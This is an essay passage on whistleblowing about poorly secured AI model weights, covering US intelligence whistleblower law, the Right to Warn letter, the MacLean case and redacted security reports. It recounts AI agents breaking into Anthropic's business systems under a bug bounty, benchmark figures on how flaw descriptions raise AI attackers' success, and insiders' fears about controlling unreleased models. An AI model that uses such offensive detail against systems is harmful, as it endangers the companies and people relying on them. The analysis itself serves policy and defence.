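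In a February 2026 letter, the senior Democrats on the two committees wrote that the Director must provide the guidance even if the inspector general has not found the complaint credible (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint*, 2026). They were writing about a May 2025 complaint whose author, as they understood it, still had no guidance. The statute's text supports them, but it provides no penalty for delay and bars courts from reviewing the Director's actions under the procedure.

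S. 4615, an intelligence bill before the U.S. Congress, would let the employee go to the committees without the Director's guidance if the Director hadn't given it within seven days of receiving the employee's statement. If the inspector general rejected a complaint on day 14 and the employee sent the statement the same day, the employee could contact the committees after day 21 even without guidance, at about the time a credible complaint would have reached them.

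The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) instead describes the change as a requirement that inspectors general provide guidance within seven days. The bill's text is more useful to a complainant, because it removes the obstacle rather than adding another deadline that officials could miss. But it would leave some employees to work out for themselves how to take a secret to Congress safely, while still bound by the rules on handling classified information.

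In the meantime, a complainant can tell any member or staffer of either committee that they have filed a complaint and when. Congress added this right in 2014. This information wouldn't help a thief, but it allows a committee to ask the Director where the complaint is.

### Protection against reprisals

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not forbid agencies to punish whistleblowers. In October 2012, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 19, which barred agencies from retaliating against intelligence employees through decisions about their jobs, or against anyone with a clearance through decisions about that clearance. A directive binds only the executive branch, and a later president can withdraw it. Congress put similar protections into law in 2014 and extended the employment protections to contractors' staff in 2018.

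Someone who believes they have suffered retaliation first complains to the inspector general of the agency concerned. According to a summary by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, employees and contractors who have exhausted that process can then ask the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community for an external review. That inspector general may convene a panel of three inspectors general to re-examine the case. If the panel finds retaliation, it can recommend that the agency reinstate the person or provide another remedy. The agency head must consider the recommendation and respond within 90 days, but does not have to follow it.

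Few cases reach an external review panel. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the inspector general's office received five new requests for external review, closed three and had 28 under evaluation. Only one panel was open, and it was still waiting for members. Over the same period, the office completed six investigations of alleged reprisal, partly substantiating one and none of the others. Four of the six had case numbers from 2023, so those complainants had apparently waited more than two years. The figures don't show whether most of the complaints were weak or the office demanded too much proof, but they suggest that an employee shouldn't count on a quick remedy.

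One of those cases shows how an agency could punish a contractor it doesn't employ. The complainant alleged that two officials in the Director's office had cut off their access to computer systems and recommended that the main contractor end their contract. The investigators found the allegation unsubstantiated. But an AI company employee working on an intelligence contract could be punished in the same way, since the company may not want to keep someone on a project if the customer objects to them.

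Unlike many private-sector whistleblowers, intelligence employees generally can't bring an ordinary lawsuit over retaliation. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues that their legal protections are ineffective partly because no independent body enforces them. It also warns that agencies can retaliate by reviewing a person's security clearance.

The executive branch controls clearances, and courts have been very reluctant to second-guess its decisions about them since the Supreme Court decided *Department of the Navy v. Egan* in 1988. Officials can suspend a clearance while they investigate, which keeps the person away from classified work even if the investigation eventually finds nothing. For a contractor who does only classified work, this can amount to dismissal.

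### Who at an AI company can use the route

The urgent-concern procedure that Congress created is open to the intelligence agencies' own employees, people on loan to them and employees of "a contractor to the intelligence community". Whether an AI company's staff can use it depends on the company's contracts and the subject of the complaint, and holding a clearance is not enough by itself.

| Insider | Can they use the urgent-concern route? |
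|---|---|
| Works on an intelligence contract and finds a gap in the system used for it | Probably |
| Works for the same company and finds a gap that affects only its own research systems | Probably not, because no federal intelligence activity is involved |
| Has a clearance for threat briefings, but the company has no intelligence contract | No |
| Has no clearance, and the company has no intelligence contract | No |

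The inspector general's office applies the contractor rule strictly. In one recent case, someone alleged that a defence contractor had used Top Secret information to make products that it sold to foreign militaries as unclassified research. The office did not consider whether this was an urgent concern, because the complainant's employer was not a contractor to an intelligence agency. It passed the allegation to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies, but the complainant lost the deadlines and the route to Congress that the urgent concern process provides.

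An AI company that sells its models to the military but not to an intelligence agency would probably be in the same position. Only some parts of the Pentagon, such as the NSA, are intelligence agencies, and a researcher who has never seen the company's contracts may not know which part is the customer. The inspector general's office could settle the question, but the researcher would have to contact it to ask.

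An AI company employee who can't use the urgent-concern route can still complain to the inspector general as a member of the public. The statute allows the office to accept complaints from "any person" about unlawful conduct, mismanagement or dangers to public safety in activities under the Director. Of the 318 complaints that the office opened between October 2025 and March 2026, 101 came from private citizens. But the law protects complainants' identities and bans reprisals against them only if they are employees of the intelligence community. The inspector general also doesn't gain power over a private company's security merely because someone has complained about it, so an outsider can reasonably expect at most a referral to an agency that has that power. The office referred 134 complaints elsewhere in those six months.

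In December 2024, Congress made it an authorised disclosure for a person without a clearance to give classified information to the inspector general, as long as they follow the security rules. An AI company employee who learns a classified fact, perhaps because a colleague was careless after a briefing, can therefore report it to the inspector general without breaking secrecy law or a non-disclosure agreement. The provision does not permit anyone to take classified documents or keep them at home. It also covers only classified information, so it does not protect someone who discloses the company's trade secrets.

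More AI staff may soon have classified knowledge but no access to the urgent-concern route. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said in August 2026 that it favoured faster clearance decisions, or one-time access to particular secrets, for leading AI companies and researchers. Its bill would also set up a three-year NSA pilot programme for sharing threat intelligence with frontier developers. These measures should help companies defend their weights, but attending a briefing would not make someone an employee of an intelligence contractor.

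### The unpublished testing framework

New US government arrangements for testing AI models are also likely to bring more company staff into contact with classified information. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires officials to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

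The order also called for a voluntary framework through which a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and help choose those partners. The government's access is subject to rules on cybersecurity, insider risk and non-disclosure. These rules seem meant mainly to protect the model while officials are using it, although the order does not say whom they bind. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licensing system.

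Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. At that point the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework was not.

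Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as it recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026). It narrowed its request in September. On 30 October the government replied that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of what it is withholding:

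- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, from May;
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that could have a covered model before its release.

The government invoked the national security exemption for the framework and the 28 messages, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security." That exemption applies only to information that an official has properly classified. So either someone classified all or part of the framework after early August, or the government is claiming an exemption that doesn't apply. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on this question in the documents it reviewed.

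If the government is right, AI companies already hold classified information, some of which the government derived from the companies' own customer lists. The staff who received the messages may know which organisations had early access to a covered model. An insider who wanted to report that one of those organisations was careless with its access might have to name it, and the name could be classified. Even saying that a particular model is covered might reveal the result of a classified test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the order gives no public definition of a covered model, so an employee can't check from public sources whether a model qualifies.

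Most knowledge about weak security probably still falls outside government secrecy, because a company that joins a voluntary programme doesn't hand its own systems to the government. This is less clear for documents the company writes for the government, such as a description of how it protects a covered model. The government can classify information that others produce for it, so the same weakness might be a trade secret in an internal email and classified in the company's submission.

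The published order does not make a participating company an intelligence contractor, so its employees could become bound to keep government secrets without gaining the right to use the urgent-concern procedure. They could still take classified information to the inspector general under the 2024 provision, but the inspector general would have no deadline for handling it and no duty under the urgent-concern procedure to send it to Congress.

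The situation is different if a company has an intelligence contract, or if an employee discovers that an intelligence agency is guarding its copy of a model badly. The agency's poor security could be a deficiency in a federal intelligence activity, which the urgent-concern procedure was designed to handle. If the agency were the NSA, the employee could take the complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general.

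## The case for a public warning that leaves out the details

An AI company may ignore an employee's complaint, and the employee may be unable to use the urgent-concern procedure. Some people think the employee should then be free to tell the public that the company's model weights are inadequately secured, as long as they don't reveal where the gap is or how to exploit it.

A company can ignore a private complaint with almost no consequences. Andrew Harris warned colleagues at Microsoft about a weakness for about four years without getting it fixed. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a study for the security consultancy Gladstone AI, quotes a former OpenAI researcher who thinks the company's executives understand the danger from spies and don't care. He reasoned that nobody would fire them for bad security, but slowing down to improve security could lose them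 the race to build the most advanced AI. He stressed that this was a guess. If he is right, employees with a better internal channel would only be telling executives what they already know.

Publicity could change their calculation. Business customers might demand evidence that the company protects their data, and a congressional committee might summon the chief executive. A newspaper story also reaches many people at once, so no single official can suppress the warning.

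Supporters also argue that the public has a right to know, because the people a stolen model could harm have no say in how much the company spends to guard it. Voters and legislators can't judge whether to regulate that spending if they don't know how bad the security is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety and security practices among the subjects the public lacks information about, and recommends whistleblower protections as one way to get it.

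Finally, supporters say that a general warning tells a capable spy very little. A foreign intelligence service that could steal model weights has probably assessed the company's defences itself. After the press reports of December 2026, an employee who called security at OpenAI or Anthropic inadequate would only be repeating what spies could read in a newspaper.

### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter demanding the freedom to raise concerns outside their companies (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their protective measures, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Confidentiality agreements prevented staff from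 raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

Seven people signed the letter by name and six signed anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four current ones were all anonymous. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who gave his name. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

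One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company backed down after media coverage. That supports the case for publicity, but reporters had leaked documents to work from. They would find it much harder to check a claim about weak security that left out the details.

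The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not use agreements to forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
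4. It will not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories qualified the fourth principle by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. Until a company provides that process, they wanted its staff to remain free to go to the public.

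William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, gives an example of how this might work in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. An imaginary employee reports a concern to a company that promises a response within 30 days, hears nothing, and then talks to a reporter while sharing as little confidential information as possible. Saunders contrasts this with an employee who skips the anonymous process and posts an angry message containing intellectual property.

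He defines trade secrets as information about how a company's systems work that a competitor could use to copy them. That definition covers algorithmic secrets, but probably not the location of a security gap, which would help a thief but wouldn't show a competitor how to build anything. The third principle could therefore protect the company's research but not the most dangerous part of a security complaint, which only the general promise to avoid unnecessary disclosure would cover. The letter covers AI risks of every kind, and someone applying its principles to weight security would need a stricter rule about disclosing details.

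Saunders also suggests that the independent organisation in the second principle could issue the public warning instead of the employee. It would receive the details in confidence, and could then announce that it had heard several serious concerns about a company and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly. Readers would have more reason to believe an organisation with a reputation to lose than an anonymous employee, and the employee would not have to speak to the press. But the organisation would hold complaints about several companies' weaknesses, which would make it worth attacking.

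### Robert MacLean and the air marshals

Robert MacLean, an American air marshal who protected flights from hijackers, went to a reporter in 2003 after trying two official channels. His warning worked within a day, but he eventually lost his job over it. The Supreme Court describes these events in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), which FindLaw reproduces in full.

On 26 July 2003, the Department of Homeland Security issued a confidential advisory that al Qaeda was planning to attack passenger flights, perhaps before the end of the summer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of the department that employed the marshals, briefed all of them in person. A few days later, it sent MacLean a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas, where he worked, until early August. He thought this was dangerous during a hijacking alert, and also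 illegal, because federal law required the agency to put a marshal on every flight that presented a high security risk.

MacLean asked a supervisor why, and learned that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the office of the department's inspector general, where a special agent told him there was "nothing that could be done."

MacLean told an MSNBC reporter about the cancellations. The reporter wrote that marshals would no longer cover cross-country or international flights because the agency didn't want to pay for overnight stays. Several members of Congress criticised the decision, and within 24 hours the TSA put marshals back on the flights.

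The agency didn't know who had spoken to the reporter. In September 2004, MacLean appeared in disguise on NBC's evening news to criticise a dress code that he believed made marshals too easy to identify. Several colleagues recognised his voice, and he admitted the earlier disclosure during the investigation that followed. The TSA fired him in April 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", which is unclassified but which its regulations forbade staff to disclose without permission. It didn't formally apply that label to the text message until August 2006.

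MacLean's disclosure is an imperfect example of a warning without details. Anyone who read the story learned what kinds of flight would have no marshals, which a hijacker would want to know. The danger passed quickly because the agency reversed its decision within a day. An AI company might need months or years to fix a serious weakness in its weight security, and a warning as specific as MacLean's would help attackers until then.

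### The Supreme Court's ruling

The federal whistleblower statute protects government employees who disclose a violation of the law or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." It excludes disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and information that an executive order requires officials to keep secret for defence or foreign policy. The text message was not classified, so the case depended on whether the first exclusion applied.

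The government argued that both the TSA's regulations and the statute that required the agency to write them prohibited MacLean's disclosure. The board that hears federal employment disputes sided with the government in 2011, an appeals court sided with MacLean in 2013, and the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court 7–2 in January 2015.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that a regulation does not count as "law" in this exception. Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section, including in the same sentence, so its use of "law" alone looked deliberate. If regulations counted as law, an agency could escape the whistleblower statute by writing a regulation against whistleblowing, although Congress had passed the statute because it did not trust agencies to police their own whistleblowers.

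Roberts also held that the statute behind the regulations did not itself prohibit anything. It required the TSA to forbid disclosures that the agency's head decided would harm transport security, which left the agency a good deal of discretion.

To show how much discretion the statute left the agency, Roberts pointed to a concession by the government. Its lawyers said that the statute required the agency to forbid disclosures like MacLean's. But they accepted that it let the agency allow an employee to reveal that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as the employee didn't specify which ones. So even the government distinguished a general warning from one that identified the flights, although it didn't promise that its regulations would allow the general warning.

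The government warned that if MacLean won, secrecy would depend on the judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not know all the reasons for a security decision. Roberts called these concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the president. Congress could change the statute or exempt the TSA from the whistleblower law, as it had already done for the CIA, the NSA and several other agencies. The president could forbid such disclosures by executive order.

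Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy. She agreed that a regulation was not enough to prohibit the disclosure, but thought the statute itself did, because it said the agency "shall" write rules against releasing harmful information. In her view, the agency had discretion only to decide which information was harmful. She noted that Congress could avoid the ruling by slightly changing the statute's wording. Until it did, she wrote, the majority left decisions about critical information "completely to the whims of individual employees."

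The Court decided only that the exception did not apply, not whether the cancellations were dangerous or illegal enough for the statute to protect MacLean. The case went back to the employment board. The government reinstated him in May 2015, and a judge formally recognised him as a whistleblower that November, more than 12 years after he spoke to the reporter. The TSA fired him again in 2019, over other allegations.

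The ruling doesn't protect an AI company's employees, because the statute MacLean relied on covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues point out. His case was about whether an agency could override that statute with its own regulations. An AI company employee who goes to the press faces a confidentiality agreement and trade secret law, and can't rely on a general federal right to disclose a danger to the public. Even a government employee could not use the ruling to justify publishing classified information about a model.

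The facts of the case help supporters of public warnings more than the law does. MacLean first went to his supervisor and an inspector general's office, and neither acted, but press coverage got results in a day. However, the problem was easy for him to explain to a reporter and easy for the public to understand. A vague complaint about how a company stores model weights may not provoke the same outrage.

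### Gladstone AI's redacted study

Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security, has tried to publicise weak security without explaining how to exploit it. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the firm had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and concluded that some top labs had pitiful protection against espionage. Insiders had told the firm that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, though nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. One researcher described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably seeing everything it did.

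For their April 2025 study, Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former state hackers. They also inspected a large data centre with former special forces soldiers. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company in the United States. They based this judgement largely on anonymous interviews, and readers can't check most of the evidence.

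The authors replaced sensitive passages with asterisks and randomised the length of each gap so that nobody could infer the missing words from their length. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that they said the unredacted version had circulated inside the White House in the weeks before publication. They also offered private briefings on some of the missing material.

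A public warning can convey how serious a problem is without describing the method. One published passage says that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for more than six months, but leaves out the component and the technique. The writers' sources had asked them to withhold these details because the attack was so cheap. The redaction has limits, because the published version still names a widely used piece of hardware as an attractive target, along with the company that makes most of the world's supply.

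A former OpenAI researcher told the study's authors about two serious weaknesses that together put the company's model weights at risk. He said that security teams and managers knew about the problems but left them unaddressed for months, and that he did not know whether anyone had since fixed them. The published study omits the technical details. In a footnote, the authors add that China probably already knew about the weaknesses, since two outside consultants had heard about them.

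That inference is plausible but not very strong. The consultants had spent years building relationships with insiders who wanted to help them, and a foreign spy may not have had the same success. Even if China did know, the details could still have helped less capable thieves.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to" and that they appeared outdated. It added that its board's safety committee oversaw a rigorous security programme. The redactions made this reply easy, because a company can truthfully say it doesn't recognise a vague claim. It also can't refute the claim in public without discussing its defences, so readers have to choose between an anonymous accusation and a general denial.

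Harris and Harris report that most American frontier companies improved their security somewhat after the firm's 2024 findings. Publicity may have contributed, but so may government pressure and the companies' growing commercial value. The study does not separate these causes.

Readers may find a warning without details more convincing if many people give it independently. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026) reported that more than two dozen sources had described growing fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources were worried about controlling the models rather than about someone stealing them. Neither company's published reply denied the problem. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. An employee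 who alone knows about a gap can't find others to confirm it, and asking around would spread the details.

### Cathedral and Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that sells AI security tools, announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral had detailed proof of the weakness and made the announcement after Anthropic had closed the gap. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the start-up as linked to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme. *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the agents exploited weaknesses in business software from other suppliers and reached employee details and internal messages.

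The Washington Post reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report, and the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarised the Post's story in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral said its agents got into Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours while working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The agents reached meeting records, details of pay and job offers, and staff conversations about advanced models.

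Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said they had not reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day. It informed federal officials and stopped using the affected software until the supplier confirmed it had fixed the problem.

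Cathedral called the incident a wake-up call, arguing that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. It added that Cathedral had spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success before turning to other suppliers' products. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

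Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He said the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better, although many companies struggle with the same risk. His assessment is valuable because Cathedral was selling products and Anthropic had a reputation to protect.

Cathedral had shown Anthropic what the agents had reached, so Anthropic couldn't dismiss the claims as unclear. It had to explain publicly what had happened and how it had responded. By then, an attacker could learn little from the story that would still work against Anthropic. An insider could aim for the same order, helping the company fix the gap before speaking publicly. But that doesn't help when the company refuses to fix anything, which is when supporters of public warnings most want insiders to speak.

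Insiders are also in a weaker position than Cathedral. The reward programme allowed outside researchers to look for flaws, even if the companies disagree about whether Cathedral stayed within the rules. An employee who entered colleagues' messages to prove a point would probably have no permission to do so.

### Conditions for going public

Two international texts set out when the law should protect someone who goes public. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect workers, including those in private companies, who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. The Tshwane Principles, which civil society organisations and academic centres completed in 2013, are non-binding recommendations about government secrets. They cover public employees and contractors.

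| | EU Whistleblower Directive | Tshwane Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Normal route | Report to an authority, with or without an internal report first; go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, usually within three months | Report internally or to an independent oversight body; go public if it fails to investigate effectively or to provide a reasonable outcome in time |
| When someone may go public immediately | An imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage; or, if they reported to an authority, a risk of retaliation or little prospect of effective action | A serious and imminent danger to people or the environment; a significant risk of retaliation or destroyed evidence; or no suitable body to tell |
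| How much they may reveal | What they reasonably believe is necessary to reveal the breach | Only what is reasonably necessary to reveal the wrongdoing |
| Weighing the harm | No separate test for each disclosure | They must reasonably believe that the public interest in the information outweighs the harm from revealing it |

An insider could argue that a gap in weight security meets the Directive's test of irreversible damage, since nobody can recall stolen weights. That is also a reason for caution, because a careless public warning could lead to the theft. The Tshwane Principles address this risk more directly by having the insider weigh the harm the disclosure might do. Both texts also support leaving out exploitable detail, since readers can understand that a company has ignored a gap for six months without knowing where it is.

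The Directive's three months would be a long wait if a thief could use the weakness today. But going public sooner might not make anyone safer, because public pressure on the company may take weeks to work.

In AIWI's guide to AI whistleblowing law, Ganz and Koch ask American legislators to protect reports made inside the company, to law enforcement and regulators, and to members of Congress, but not public disclosure. They acknowledge that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of urgent or grave public danger, or when wrongdoing persistently goes unaddressed. They decline to recommend that protection because it is "unprecedented in the US".

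AIWI's reason is based on American legal precedent, not on whether public warnings are dangerous. It is too broad if it includes government employees, since MacLean relied on a federal statute to defend a disclosure to a reporter. It makes more sense for private companies, where a bill protecting reports to officials would have clearer American models to follow. If Congress took AIWI's advice, the law would protect an employee who told a senator about a security gap, but not one who told a newspaper.

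## How much detail a report needs and how much helps a thief

An engineer needs to know which system is weak in order to repair it, but a newspaper can warn that a company guards its model weights badly without that detail. The choice between reporting internally, reporting to a government and warning the public therefore depends partly on how much detail each recipient needs and how much work that detail would save a thief.

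### Four levels of detail

An imaginary AI company's policy allows 40 accounts to read the weights of one of its best models. In January an access review, a routine check of who can open which files, shows that more than 300 accounts can read the weights. An engineer who took part in the review tells the responsible manager that month, but by September the number has not fallen.

The engineer can describe this gap at four levels of detail.

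| Level of detail | In the example | Who needs it | What it saves a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Someone could take the model's weights | Everyone who receives a report | Almost nothing, though it suggests that an attempt might succeed |
| Kind of failure | Too many accounts can read the weights | Directors, legislators and investigators | Some planning, because the thief can concentrate on staff accounts |
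| Location | The system and the groups of accounts | Whoever checks or repairs the gap | Most of the search |
| Method | How to use an account to copy the weights unnoticed | Usually nobody | Most of the remaining work |

A report that says only that someone could steal the weights seldom gives anyone enough to act on. A director who reads it can't tell whether the company has broken its own rules or has spent less on security than one employee would like. If the report also names the kind of failure, such as more accounts having access to the weights than policy allows, the company can check by counting the accounts. The complaint is then harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

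Few readers of a report need to know how a thief would exploit the weakness. If the policy allows 40 accounts and the list has more than 300, the list alone proves that the policy was broken. The method matters mainly when the people responsible doubt that the weakness is serious, as Microsoft's security team did when Andrew Harris reported one. Even then, the engineer can explain the method in person to one qualified colleague instead of writing it down.

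Researchers who test AI models' hacking skills often vary how much they tell the model about a flaw, and their results give a rough idea of how much each level of detail helps an attacker. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,507 old flaws in open-source software. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of them from the code alone and about 9% with a short description. It did much better when it was also given the flaw's location or the repaired code. GPT-4.1 is long out of date, but descriptions still help newer models. In *AgentXploit* (2026), a test on 72 flaws in AI agents, an AI attacker succeeded 59% of the time when it had to find the flaw itself and 88% when it received a full description.

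The value of a hint depends on what the attacker already knows. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), telling AI models which web addresses were vulnerable raised their success rate by 12 percentage points on average, and further hints added only 3. Once the models had broken in and had to move through a network, a map of the network added nothing, while hints about particular flaws added 13 points. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave AI agents software patches, from which they could work out where the flaws had been. Adding a written description barely changed their results. One agent built a working attack in 12 of 50 cases with the patch alone and in 10 of 50 with the description as well. In one case, however, the description shortened another agent's attempt from 10.7 hours to 2.6 and cut the cost from $56 to $9.

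In all these tests, the attacker could study the software. Nobody outside the imaginary company can read its list of accounts, so knowing the location of the weakness would probably save an outside thief more time than it saved the models. Knowing the kind of failure would save less, because RAND already lists misused credentials and bribed or threatened staff among the routes to model weights, and a capable thief would try them without a hint.

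### A summary and an annex

The engineer can put the consequence and the kind of failure in a summary that is safe to circulate, and the location in a restricted annex. The summary might read:

> The company's policy allows 40 accounts to read the weights of one of its leading models. An access review in January found that more than 300 could. The responsible manager has known this since then, and the number had not fallen by September. Someone who controlled one of these accounts might be able to take the model. The company should recount the accounts within a week, remove access that people don't need, and check whether anyone has misused their access. A restricted annex identifies the records.

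The annex would have real names and numbers in place of the brackets:

> Restricted annex, for [two named people] only
>
> - System: [internal name]
> - Access review: [reference number, date and owner]
> - Accounts beyond the policy: [names of the groups, without passwords]
> - Policy: [title, version and section]
> - Earlier warnings: [dates, recipients and reference numbers]
> - Records to preserve: [names and dates of the access logs]
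> - Not checked: [other safeguards that might stop someone copying the weights]

This annex mostly lists where to look and contains no method or company files, so it is useful mainly to someone who can already open the company's records. That could include a thief who has got inside, so the engineer should send it separately from the summary, through a channel the recipient has approved. The last entry is there because the engineer may be wrong. For example, if the company requires a second person's approval before anyone copies the files, the extra accounts break the policy but are less dangerous than they look.

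| Recipient | What they receive | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Board member | The summary; the annex goes to the person the board picks to check it | Order a recount and set a deadline |
| Investigator | The summary and the annex | Obtain the review and the logs, and question the manager |
| Member of Congress | The summary; cleared committee staff can ask for the annex | Demand an explanation or a briefing from the company |
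| Reporter | One sentence: the company has known for eight months that its protection of model weights breaks its own policy | Ask the company for comment and publish |

The reporter's sentence leaves out the accounts because readers can judge the company's delay without knowing about them. This version is also the hardest to check, because the company can refuse to comment and the reporter has no right to see the review.

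The summary should contain only facts that the investigator also has, and the reporter should be told only facts that are in the summary. If the engineer instead gave a date to one recipient and a team's name to another, someone who obtained both versions could combine the two details.

Intelligence staff already write complaints in two parts, and the 2019 complaint that the acting Director held back had a classified appendix. Sensitive details can't always be separated cleanly, and officials have argued over how sensitive the contents of the May 2025 complaint are. People who report weaknesses also need a safe place to send the annex. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second in importance among AI security priorities, which suggests that companies and officials don't yet have good ones.

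### The risk of a leak and the risk of delay

Sending a report to more people makes a leak more likely, but sending it to too few may leave the gap open for longer. To compare the two risks with invented numbers, suppose that each person who reads the annex has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others, and that a thief has a 3% chance each month of finding the open gap without help.

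| Event | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 8 readers leaks the annex | 1 − 0.99⁸ | about 8% |
| At least one of 40 readers leaks the annex | 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ | about 33% |
| A thief finds the gap within 8 months | 1 − 0.97⁸ | about 22% |

On these numbers, a month of delay adds about as much risk as three extra readers. An engineer who sent the annex to 40 people instead of 8 would have to close the gap more than ten months sooner to make up for it. A report to eight colleagues who repair the gap within weeks is by far the safest choice. If they do nothing for eight months, the chance of a leak or a discovery rises to about 28%.

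Small changes to the inputs can reverse the comparison. If each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking, 40 readers create a risk of only about 4%. If the thief has a 0.5% chance of succeeding each month, eight months of delay also create a risk of about 4%. Nobody has measured either probability for AI companies.

The comparison also counts every leak as equal to a thief finding the gap. Many leaks would reach someone harmless, or a thief after the repair. If only one leak in four reaches a thief in time, the risk from 40 readers falls from 33% to about 10%, less than half the risk from eight months of delay.

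Readers in the same office don't leak independently, because they share an email system and a single break-in could expose all their copies. For a given risk per reader, the chance of at least one leak is therefore lower than the formula gives. But if the email system is already compromised, limiting the report to two people in that office won't protect it. The thief's chance of finding the gap may also change from month to month. For a gap that has survived for years, it may be below 3% until a new AI tool makes the gap easy to find.

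The result depends most on the assumption that every reader sees the annex. If 40 people read the summary and only three read the annex, the chance that the annex leaks is about 3%, roughly the same as the risk from one month of delay. A split report can therefore reach enough people to pressure the company without revealing the location to all of them.

The same arithmetic can test the objection that even a vague public warning attracts thieves. Suppose a warning raises their monthly chance of finding the gap from 3% to 4%. The warning still lowers the total risk if it leads the company to close the gap in less than six months instead of eight. If the company ignores the warning and takes eight months, the risk rises from 22% to about 28%.

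### Whether publication speeds up attacks or repairs

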